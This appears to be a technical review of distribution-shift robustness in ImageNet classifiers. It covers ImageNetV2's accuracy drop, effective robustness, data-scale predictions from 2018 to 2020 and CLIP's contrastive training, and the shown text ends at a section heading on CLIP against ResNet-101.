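ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 are easy to compare because they have the same accuracy on ImageNet. Most pairs of networks differ in accuracy, and the one that scores higher on a shifted test set may simply be the better classifier overall. To tell whether a network is unusually robust, researchers need to know how much accuracy networks that score similarly on ImageNet normally lose. Tests on ImageNetV2, the variant that most closely resembles ImageNet, showed how regular that loss is.

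### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had been tuning networks against the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images for years, and Recht and colleagues wanted to find out whether this had inflated reported accuracies. They searched Flickr as ImageNet's organisers had done, kept to photographs uploaded in a similar period, and showed the candidates to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48, with instructions based on the originals. At least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class.

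The grids also contained some of the old validation images, which gave the researchers a distribution of selection frequencies for each class. They drew ten new images per class to match that distribution. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had selection frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that range. Finally, they removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

Top-1 accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. The last row of the table shows a method from before convolutional networks became standard.

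| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Rank on ImageNet | Rank on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

A straight line described the results well:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot\mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%.$$

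Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new one. If years of tuning had produced gains specific to the old images, the latest networks should have gained little on the new ones. Sampling error was also too small to explain the drop, since it is about one point with 10,000 images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, but conceded that they could not rule out from this trend that accuracy on the old test set was inflated by the same amount for every network.

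To test how image selection affected accuracy, they built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. When they required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, average accuracy was only 3.2 points lower than on the original set. When they took the ten most often selected images in each class, it was 2.1 points higher. Average accuracy varied by about 14 points across the three new sets, although all three contain correctly labelled photographs. Accuracy varied by the same amount among all the convolutional networks they tested that were better than AlexNet.

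### A bias from noisy measurements

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020) traced much of the drop to the matching step. They compare it to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of trick coins that always land heads. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time. The two piles now have matching records, but the fair coins that were kept are still fair.

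Selection frequencies based on ten workers are noisy in the same way. The Flickr pool contained many poor examples, so a candidate that scored 0.75 had more likely been lucky than an ImageNet picture with the same score, which came from a set that people had already filtered. Engstrom and colleagues worked this out for a simple case. Let $p_1$ be the distribution of true selection frequencies in ImageNet and $p_{\text{pool}}$ the distribution in the pool. If these are the beta distributions $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)$ and $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$, matching on the answers of $n$ workers produces the mixture

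$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_1 + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{pool}}.$$

With ten workers and $\alpha=\beta=2$, about 29% of the new set looks like the unfiltered pool. The bias shrinks as more workers judge each image but never reaches zero.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed the ImageNetV2 images and a sample of the originals to 40 workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the new images, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Stricter screening of workers probably explains why both figures rose, but the originals also now scored higher than the new images. The data from Recht and colleagues contained the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14.

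Reweighting the new images to match the old ones on the remeasured frequencies cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some noise remained even with 40 workers, and two methods of correcting for it reduced the drop further, to 4.6 points and 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The slope of the line fell from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so the data no longer clearly support the claim that better networks lose less on ImageNetV2. The corrected line still doesn't flatten, so the evidence against overfitting to the old test set still holds.

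### People on both test sets

About eight of the 11.7 points therefore come from images that crowd workers select less often. Whether this part of the drop counts as a failure of the networks depends on whether people also find these images harder to label. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this on five members of their team in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. After training on other ImageNet images, each person labelled 1,000 images from each set, shuffled together, and could consult a 400-page guide and 100 example photographs per class. They took a median of 26 seconds per image.

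The researchers measured multi-label accuracy, under which an answer is correct if it names any class that reviewers accepted for the image. They used this measure because 18% of the validation images had more than one correct label.

| Labeller | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| EfficientNet-B8 with AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| ResNeXt trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% |
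| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

The networks lost 5 to 8 points, while each person's score changed by less than one. With 1,000 images per set, each score is uncertain by one or two points, but a large human drop is unlikely when all five people's scores barely changed. Three of the five had reviewed labels for these test images months earlier, but the scores of the other two, D and E, were just as stable.

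The two studies are compatible. A crowd worker scanning a grid of 48 pictures may skip a poor example that a trained person with a guide labels correctly. The ImageNetV2 images are less obvious examples of their classes, which hardly affects careful people but lowers networks' accuracy by several points. A classifier could therefore do equally well on both sets.

### Effective and relative robustness

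Taori and colleagues turned the linear trend into a measure of robustness. They illustrate the need for it with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A. Both the shifted score and the size of the drop depend on a model's standard accuracy, so neither is a fair measure of robustness by itself.

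Their solution is to compare each model with what its standard accuracy predicts. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted set. The baseline function $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would have. Effective robustness is the difference:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

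To obtain $\beta$, they fitted a straight line to models trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness. They fitted it to the logits of the accuracies, where $\mathrm{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x)) = w\cdot\mathrm{logit}(x) + b.$$

Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a line through the raw numbers eventually predicts impossible values. Logits have no such limits.

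Take a slope of $w=1$ and an intercept of $b=-0.6$, values chosen for illustration. A model with 76% on ImageNet has a logit of $\ln(0.76/0.24)\approx 1.15$. Subtracting 0.6 gives 0.55, which converts back to an accuracy of about 63.5%. If the model actually scores 70% on the shifted set, its effective robustness is 6.5 points. The same line makes these predictions at other accuracies:

| ImageNet accuracy | Predicted accuracy on the shifted set | Drop (points) |
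|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.4% | 14.6 |
| 76% | 63.5% | 12.5 |
| 90% | 83.2% | 6.8 |

All three models in the table have an effective robustness of zero, although the best one loses less than half as much accuracy under distribution shift as the worst.

Inaccurate models can also have high effective robustness. Replacing half of the 76% model's answers with random guesses among 1,000 classes lowers its accuracy to about 38% on ImageNet and from 63.5% to about 32% on the shifted set. The line predicts 25% on the shifted set for a model with 38% on ImageNet, so the degraded model has an effective robustness of 6.6 points, slightly more than that of the model that reached 70%. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that this kind of mixing always produces models above the trend.

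For this reason Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness. If $f'$ is a version of model $f$ that someone has modified to make it more robust, its relative robustness is

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

The model with random answers has a relative robustness $\tau$ of about −32 points. Adversarial training had a relative robustness of −4.7 points on ImageNet-R, where an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 31.4% and the standard one scored 36.1%. A useful method must have both effective and relative robustness above zero.

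### 204 models in 213 test conditions

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, most of them synthetic. The models included 78 standard ones, which set the baseline, and 86 whose developers had tried to improve robustness, for example through adversarial training or data augmentation.

The line fitted the standard models closely on most natural shifts. The share of variation it explained, $r^2$, was 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on both ObjectNet and a set of single frames from videos. It was 0.83 on a second set of video frames, probably because the categories of those videos do not match ImageNet classes well.

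Hardly any method raised a model's accuracy on these four sets above the level expected from its standard accuracy, apart from small gains for some models trained on far more images. Adversarial training did better on a different test, which requires a model to classify every one of several neighbouring video frames correctly. Its average effective robustness was 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other, but its relative robustness was negative on both, at −8.5 and −0.7 points for versions of ResNet-50. Adversarially trained models were more consistent from frame to frame but classified fewer individual frames correctly.

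In the same study, robustness to synthetic changes was a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions, which accounts for about 6% of the variation, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors than the average over all corruptions, but training on brightness changes did not make models substantially more robust to the natural shifts.

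These correlations are limited because almost no model had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which left little variation for any synthetic test to predict. On ImageNet-R, where models differed more, some of the same methods worked. A model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix reached an effective robustness of 11.2 points, and one adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points, with a relative robustness of 5.7. The conclusion that robustness methods don't transfer to natural shifts is well supported for new photographs but doesn't hold for drawings and other renditions.

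### What a straight line says about shortcuts

Shortcuts do not explain most of the progress on ImageNet, because accuracy on ObjectNet kept rising with accuracy on ImageNet. ObjectNet assigns rooms at random, so if the rise from 76% to 83% on ImageNet had come entirely from better use of rooms and backgrounds, accuracy on ObjectNet would have levelled off. Networks improved mostly by learning things that also hold in staged photographs. This agrees with the results on ImageNet-9, where more accurate networks were generally less easily misled by a swapped background. ImageNetV2 is weaker evidence on this point because its pictures come from the same website as many of the originals. Its pictures of tench, for example, presumably still show anglers holding the fish, and a shortcut that works on both sets raises both scores.

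The line is nevertheless consistent with widespread shortcuts. If all networks rely on the same fragile cues to a similar degree, the whole line moves down and the points stay close to it. Nearly every network lies well below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal, while the five people tested by Shankar and colleagues lie almost on it.

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each network $j$ has a skill $s_j$, and the network is right with probability $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the network's accuracy is

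$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Applying $\Phi^{-1}$, which stretches the scale much as the logit does, leaves a linear function of $s_j$, so the transformed accuracies on any two test sets lie on a line. In this model, networks differ only in the single number $s_j$. A network that recognised objects by shape while the others used texture would need a second number, and it would leave the line on a test set that changes texture. Recht and colleagues presented the model as an illustration and not as the true explanation, but under it the close fit implies that networks from AlexNet onwards differed mainly in overall skill on these test sets, and only a little in which kinds of images they classified well.

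Even when $r^2$ is 0.95, networks with the same ImageNet accuracy can differ meaningfully in accuracy under distribution shift. The $r^2$ is high partly because the networks cover a very wide range of accuracies. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 have the same ImageNet accuracy, but Taesiri and colleagues measured ObjectNet scores that were 5 points apart.

### The trend beyond ImageNet

Miller and colleagues tested how general the line is by training more than 3,000 models on several datasets, including many on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding similar training pictures, fell on the same line as neural networks. Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training images moved it along the line. The fit was also close on satellite photographs taken years after the training images ($r^2=0.98$).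 It was looser on camera-trap pictures from new locations, where models pretrained on ImageNet and models trained from scratch followed different lines ($r^2=0.88$ and $r^2=0.54$, respectively).

This regularity is surprising because standard theory guarantees only that the two accuracies will be close if the two distributions are close. The theory allows any pattern within that limit. Miller and colleagues proved that a line does arise in a simplified task with two classes. In the training data, the examples of the classes are spread around the points $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The shift changes the distance between the classes by a factor $\alpha$ and the spread by a factor $\gamma$, and it moves the classes by an amount $\beta$ (here a number, not the baseline function) in a random direction $\Delta$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$,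 the accuracies satisfy

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

In a very high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term is close to zero and the remaining terms give a line.

The last term also captures the effect of shortcuts. If the shift moves the data along a direction that some classifiers rely on, those classifiers lose more accuracy than others and the points scatter. Miller and colleagues describe two related cases. In one, an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the shift, and the points no longer follow the line. In the other, a model trained on additional data that contain information about the shift can end up above the line, as CLIP had already done on several of the ImageNet variants.

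When the line holds, anyone choosing between models for a shifted setting can pick the one that does best on the ordinary test. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that where accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks give the same answer tend to lie on a similar one. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so researchers can use it to estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled images.

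### Where the line breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues found clear exceptions themselves. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images reduced the fit to 0.44. Their theory suggested that this happened because the noise was equally strong in all directions, while natural images vary much more in some directions than in others. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, the fit rose to 0.93.

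The more worrying exception was Camelyon17, a dataset of breast tissue images that tests whether classifiers can detect tumours at a hospital that contributed no training images. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one, so the ordinary test was almost no help in predicting which models would work there.

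Models that are more accurate on data like their training data can even be less accurate on shifted data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution), Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) give the example of two classes whose typical backgrounds are swapped in the shifted test set. The more a model uses the background, the better it does on the original test set and the worse it does on the shifted one. They also proved that, for a simple linear model, adding one spurious feature lowers the error on data like the training data and raises it on shifted data, provided that the feature's link to the answer changes enough.

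The researchers used Camelyon17 to test whether higher accuracy on familiar hospitals can come with lower accuracy on a new one. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting points, froze them, and retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. For most of the ten networks, the versions that did better on familiar hospitals did worse on the new one, though their accuracies on familiar hospitals differed only slightly. To widen that range, the researchers also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. The results then clearly showed a trend of accuracy on the new hospital falling as accuracy on familiar hospitals rose, alongside another trend in which both rose together.

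Earlier studies could easily have missed the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift, because selecting models by ordinary accuracy discards the models that would reveal it. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse correlation turned into a vertical band. Four of five further datasets also showed inverse correlations to some extent, including Waterbirds, where most training pictures show each kind of bird against its usual background.

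Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can also be enough to produce a negative correlation. Shortcut features make this more likely because they tend to overshadow the more complex features that define the class.

These findings do not contradict the results on ImageNetV2, which Teney and colleagues place at the mild end of a scale of shifts. In their Camelyon17 experiment, they retrained only the last layers, partly with a method designed to find unusual solutions, and they say it is difficult to estimate how often inverse correlations occur. But even if accuracy on one shifted test set rises with accuracy on ImageNet, it may not rise under a shift that reverses a cue, and the natural ImageNet variants seldom reverse cues.

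### The choice of baseline

Effective robustness also depends on which test set is treated as in-distribution. ImageNet is the obvious choice for models trained on ImageNet, but it is somewhat out-of-distribution for models trained on captioned web images, as Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*.

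One study compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. It also built a test set matching the CLIP models' training data by holding out part of YFCC and labelling it automatically, matching captions to ImageNet class names. With ImageNet accuracy as the baseline, the YFCC models looked more robust because they scored higher on ImageNetV2 than the line fitted to the ImageNet models predicted. With YFCC accuracy as the baseline, the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust. Each group looked better when the baseline did not match its training data, because its low baseline accuracy led to a low predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2.

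Shi and colleagues therefore predict the shifted accuracy from both tests, with $x$ and $y$ as a model's accuracies on the two:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x,y)) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b.$$

With accuracy on two test sets as baselines, the fitted line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is a model's height above it. Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to models trained on either of two datasets or on mixtures of them. They compared CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models on CIFAR-10.2, a newer version of the CIFAR-10 test set. The ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points with CIFAR-10 as the only baseline, but 0.6 points with both baselines. The average prediction error fell from 2.2 points to 0.95. Part of that improvement is automatic, since a fit with two predictors is at least as good as a fit with one, but the drop in the ImageNet models'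 effective robustness is not. Shi and colleagues report that the advantage of CLIP-like models over ImageNet models also shrinks when both baselines are used.

The method assumes that the two ordinary tests resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted set. This is reasonable when the ordinary tests are ImageNet and YFCC and the shifted set consists of sketches, but doubtful if the web collection also contains many sketches. Accuracy on such a collection partly measures the same skill as the shifted test, so controlling for it hides a real benefit of the broader data.

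The right baseline depends on the question. For someone who needs a classifier for drawings, its accuracy on drawings matters, whatever the baseline predicts. The double baseline is more useful for finding causes. If a model trained on captions is no more robust than its accuracy on both ordinary tests predicts, its advantage probably comes from its training images, not from learning from text.

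## What researchers expected more data to do, 2018 to 2020

Nearly all the networks that define these trend lines had trained on the same 1.28 million photographs. By 2018 a few companies could train on hundreds of times as many, and researchers disagreed about how much that would help. Several of them wrote down their views between January 2018 and July 2020. Some of their statements are predictions that can be checked against later results, while others only describe the networks of their time.

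### Doubts about deep learning in general

The broadest doubts were about deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, in general. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning* (January 2018) that the approach "may well be approaching a wall". His main complaint was that networks do well only on new cases that resemble the training examples. He recalled a 1997 experiment in which he had trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks correctly copied some even numbers they had never seen, but when given 15 they produced 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the training examples had never required a final 1. Adding more layers did not help.

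In early 2018, Marcus wrote that "as yet there is no general solution within deep learning" to this problem. He predicted that deep learning would need to be combined with other techniques to reach general intelligence, a prediction that no test of image classifiers can settle. He granted that deep learning worked well for classifying images and sounds when data were plentiful.

He also quoted two remarks more relevant to vision. François Chollet, who wrote the Keras software library for neural networks, had said in December 2017 that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory". Geoffrey Hinton and two co-authors had argued that convolutional networks would struggle with new viewpoints, because their design copes with an object that moves across the image but not with one that turns. They wrote that covering every angle would require either a grid of feature detectors or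 a labelled training set that grew exponentially. ObjectNet's randomly assigned rotations later tested this kind of difficulty.

The press mostly described failures. Quanta Magazine (September 2018) described "why neural networks fail when scenes get weird" and blamed a design in which information flows only forwards, so that early mistakes carry through to the final guess. Wolpert, writing for the University of California about experiments on object shape, quoted the psychologist Philip Kellman: "The machines have severe limitations that we need to understand." Both statements are about the networks of the time, not the size of the training set.

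### Expectations about larger image collections

Image classification specialists wrote about data more directly. In December 2019, Barbu and colleagues wrote that "scale is not enough because of rare events and biases", citing earlier evidence that accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of training images. They argued that the benefits of more data "eventually saturate", and that changes in network design aimed at viewpoint, rotation and background "may provide the next large performance increase". They also wrote that the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet "does not show signs of closing", but this describes only networks trained on ImageNet, so it doesn't show what a larger training set would do.

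Geirhos and colleagues wrote in April 2020 that shortcut opportunities "rarely disappear by adding more data". This is a claim about datasets, so higher accuracy on shifted images would not refute it. In a larger dataset, cows may still appear mostly on grass, yet a network trained on it may recognise cows on beaches better because it has seen more of them. Geirhos and colleagues added that overcoming shortcut learning entirely "may potentially be impossible". No experiment could refute that, because a test rules out only the shortcuts it covers. They also wrote that as models improve, tests of generalisation "will need to evolve as well", which is easier to check.

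In July 2020, Taori and colleagues wrote that even a thousand times more data "is far from closing the accuracy gaps", so robustness on real images "will likely require new algorithmic ideas". But training on a more diverse dataset was the only method in their study that improved robustness on several natural shifts, and they called for a better understanding of how training data affect robustness.

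In a March 2021 revision of the ImageNet-A paper, Hendrycks and colleagues argued for new architectures over more data, but that is too late to count as an expectation from this period.

### Results from networks trained on more images

In the largest experiment, Facebook researchers trained networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images and then adapted them to ImageNet (Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues, 2018, *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*). The best network reached 85.4% on ImageNet, compared with 79.8% for the same design trained on ImageNet alone. Each tenfold increase in the number of images raised accuracy by roughly the same amount, and larger networks gained more. From 1 billion to 3.5 billion images, accuracy rose less than this pattern would give, even on tasks where it still had plenty of room to rise.

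The choice of hashtags also affected performance. Networks trained on 1,500 hashtags matched to the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes did better on those classes than networks trained on 17,000 general hashtags, but worse on a version of ImageNet with 9,000 classes.

Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, tested the Instagram networks on altered images. For one design, Instagram pretraining raised ImageNet accuracy from 79.3% to 82.2%. Errors on corrupted images, measured relative to AlexNet's, fell from 66.6% to 51.7%. Shape bias rose from 26% to 39%, and the largest Instagram network reached 43%, compared with 96% for people. Training on nearly 800 times as many images therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap in shape bias between this design and people. Orhan wrote that the networks' strong texture bias was "unlikely to be solved by simply increasing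 the training data size". He based this prediction on a single increase in data, because his four Instagram networks had all trained on about the same number of images and differed only in size.

By May 2020 there was stronger evidence that more data helped on ObjectNet. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues at Google (2019) pretrained networks on either the ImageNet benchmark, the full ImageNet collection or JFT-300M, an internal dataset with automatically generated labels, of which about 20% were wrong. They then fine-tuned each network on ImageNet. The table gives top-1 accuracy on the ObjectNet classes shared with ImageNet.

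| Network | 1.3 million images | 14 million images | 300 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.8% | 35.0% | 37.6% |
| ResNet-50, three times as wide | 33.7% | 40.3% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-101, three times as wide | 34.6% | 44.3% | 54.6% |
| ResNet-152, four times as wide | 36.0% | 47.0% | 58.7% |

The largest dataset added 7 points for the smallest network and 23 for the largest. The best network reached 80.0% top-5 accuracy, almost 25 points above the previous record.

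Part of this gain reflects better accuracy in general, since the largest network's ImageNet score also rose, from 81.3% to 87.5%. A line through the scores that Taesiri and colleagues measured for AlexNet and ResNet-50 gives a rough estimate of that part. With a line through the raw accuracies, the ImageNet improvement alone would add about 7 points on ObjectNet, leaving about 16 points of extra robustness. With a line through the logits of the accuracies, it would add about 16 points, leaving about 7.

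The same numbers gave reason in 2020 to doubt that more data alone would be enough to reach human accuracy. If accuracy follows $a + b\log_{10}N$ for $N$ training images, the step from 14 to 300 million images in the bottom row gives a $b$ of about 9 points per tenfold increase. Getting from 58.7% to the 95% that people scored would then take about four more tenfold increases, or trillions of images. The same calculation with top-5 accuracy gives about 20 billion. The human score came from a slightly different task and matches neither measure exactly. Both calculations assume that the new images would be of the same kind as the old ones.

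In a smaller test of how backgrounds affect classifiers, Kolesnikov and colleagues pasted 81 objects from 20 classes onto 41 backgrounds each, including a kitchen and an underwater scene. As accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark rose, accuracy on these pictures levelled off for networks pretrained only on ImageNet but kept rising for larger networks with more pretraining data. The networks trained only on ImageNet also tended to name absent objects that suited the background, while the network trained on 300 million images tended to name the pasted object with confidence.

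The most striking score was on ImageNet-A. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, used Google's 300 million images without their labels. Their method had three steps:

1. A "teacher" network trained on ImageNet predicts labels for the extra images, and the researchers keep those on which a network trained on ImageNet is fairly confident.
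2. A "student" network, at least as large as the teacher, trains on ImageNet and the newly labelled images together. Random distortions of the images and randomly disabled parts of the network make its task harder.
3. The student becomes the next teacher, and the process repeats.

The final network scored 83.7% on ImageNet-A, compared with 61.0% for the largest Instagram network and 4.7% for a ResNet-101. The final network's architecture scored 49.6% when trained without the extra images, so more than half of the improvement over ResNet-101 came without extra data. This is less surprising given that ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified.

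On ImageNetV2, extra data helped much less. Taori and colleagues reported that, in the best case, it reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. That case was the Noisy Student network, and the 1.1-point difference is its effective robustness. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points and several Instagram networks had 1.5, so "best" seems to mean the smallest remaining drop. A ResNet-101 trained on Google's 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points. On ImageNet-R, the gain from extra data reached 29.1 points for one model but again varied widely between models.

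To find out why the gains were so uneven, Taori and colleagues shrank ImageNet, cutting the number of images per class by factors of 2 to 32 in one experiment and the number of classes to 500, 250 and 125 in another. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. They acknowledged that random subsets of ImageNet are a limited stand-in for a growing dataset. Such subsets test the effect of having more images of the same kind, whereas the Instagram and Google collections also contained different kinds of images.

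### Predictions that later results can check

The statements quoted above give no deadlines or numerical probabilities. At most, they say "likely" or "unlikely". The list restates six of them with criteria for what evidence would count for or against each one. This report added the criteria because the researchers did not set any.

1. Robustness to natural shifts will require new algorithmic ideas (Taori and colleagues, July 2020). Evidence for this would be drops on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet that persist as training sets grow and shrink only with new methods. Evidence against it would be networks that use methods already known in July 2020 and, after training on more or different images, lose as little accuracy as people do.

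2. The benefits of more data will level off on ObjectNet, and the next large gain may come from designs that deal with viewpoint, rotation and background (Barbu and colleagues, December 2019). A plateau well below the human score of 95% would support this. Steady progress towards 95% by general-purpose networks, as their training sets grow, would refute it.

3. Texture bias will survive larger training sets (Orhan, 2019). The measure is shape bias on the original cue-conflict images. The prediction holds if networks trained on more labelled images stay far below the human 96%. It fails if they come close with no change in architecture or training objective.

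4. Larger datasets will still contain shortcut opportunities (Geirhos and colleagues, April 2020). A controlled test in which a network trained on hundreds of millions of images follows a spurious cue from its own training data would count in favour. Because "rarely" allows exceptions, only repeated searches that find no such cue, in several large datasets, would count against it.

5. Tests of generalisation will need to change as models improve (also Geirhos and colleagues, April 2020). This is right if models match people on the ImageNet variants but fail newer tests that people find easy. It is wrong if models that match people on the old tests also match them on the new ones.

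6. Neural networks will continue to fail outside their training space (Marcus, January 2018, read as a forecast). Checking this requires knowing what the training set lacks. If a network has never seen a drawing, low accuracy on drawings at every scale of network and dataset would support the claim, and accuracy close to its level on photographs would refute it.

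## CLIP and the rise in scores on shifted test sets

OpenAI released CLIP in January 2021, six months after Taori and colleagues wrote that robustness would likely require new algorithmic ideas. Its best model was not trained on ImageNet's labels, yet it matched a ResNet-101 on ImageNet and lost far less accuracy than the ResNet did on ObjectNet, on drawings and on ImageNet-A.

### How CLIP learns from captions

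Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million image-text pairs by searching public web sources for 500,000 queries, keeping at most 20,000 pairs for each. The queries included every word that appears at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, the titles of popular articles, and all WordNet headings not already on the list. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so CLIP was almost certainly trained on captioned pictures of most ImageNet classes, even though its ImageNet test is called zero-shot.

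CLIP has two networks. An image encoder, either a ResNet or a vision transformer, turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, also a neural network of the transformer type, turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both so that a picture and its own caption get similar lists.

Each training step uses a batch of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs. Let $u_i$ be the list for image $i$ and $v_j$ the list for caption $j$, both scaled to length 1, and let $s_{ij} = u_i\cdot v_j$ be their similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. The loss is

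$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption $i$, out of all the images. Each term is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier, with the captions or images in the batch in place of a fixed list of classes. Guessing at random gives a loss of $\ln 32{,}768\approx 10.4$.

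The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities, and the model learns it along with the weights. At 0.01, the lowest value allowed in training, a caption whose similarity is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 148 times ($e^5$) the probability.

OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, explains that the company chose this contrastive loss because it needed less compute. The team had first trained a network to generate captions. In small and medium-sized experiments, training a network to pick the right caption from a batch reached a given zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet 4 to 10 times more efficiently. Replacing the ResNet with a vision transformer gave a further gain in training efficiency of about three times. The best model still took two weeks to train on 256 GPUs.

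### From class names to a classifier

After training, CLIP can sort pictures into any list of classes:

1. Put each class name into a short caption, such as "A photo of a goldfish."
2. Run the captions through the text encoder, which gives one list of numbers $w_c$ per class.
3. Run the picture through the image encoder and choose the class whose list is most similar to the picture's.

The probability of class $c$ for an image with list $u$ is

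$$p(c\mid u) = \frac{e^{u\cdot w_c/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{u\cdot w_k/\tau}}.$$

The last layer of an ordinary classifier performs the same calculation. A ResNet learns the weights $w_c$ from labelled pictures, whereas CLIP's text encoder computes them from the class names, so a new list of names gives a new classifier without further training.

The wording of the captions affects CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. A bare class name is unlike most captions on the web and can be ambiguous, because ImageNet has one class for the crane that lifts loads and another for the bird. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet by putting "A photo of a" before each name, and another 3.5 by averaging the lists from 80 different phrasings. Some of those phrasings mention drawings, tattoos or origami, which are also kinds of picture in ImageNet-R. The researchers acknowledged that they had repeatedly checked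 scores on full validation sets while developing CLIP, so its zero-shot scores don't come from a completely blind test, although they didn't use ImageNet labels to train its weights.

### CLIP against a ResNet-101

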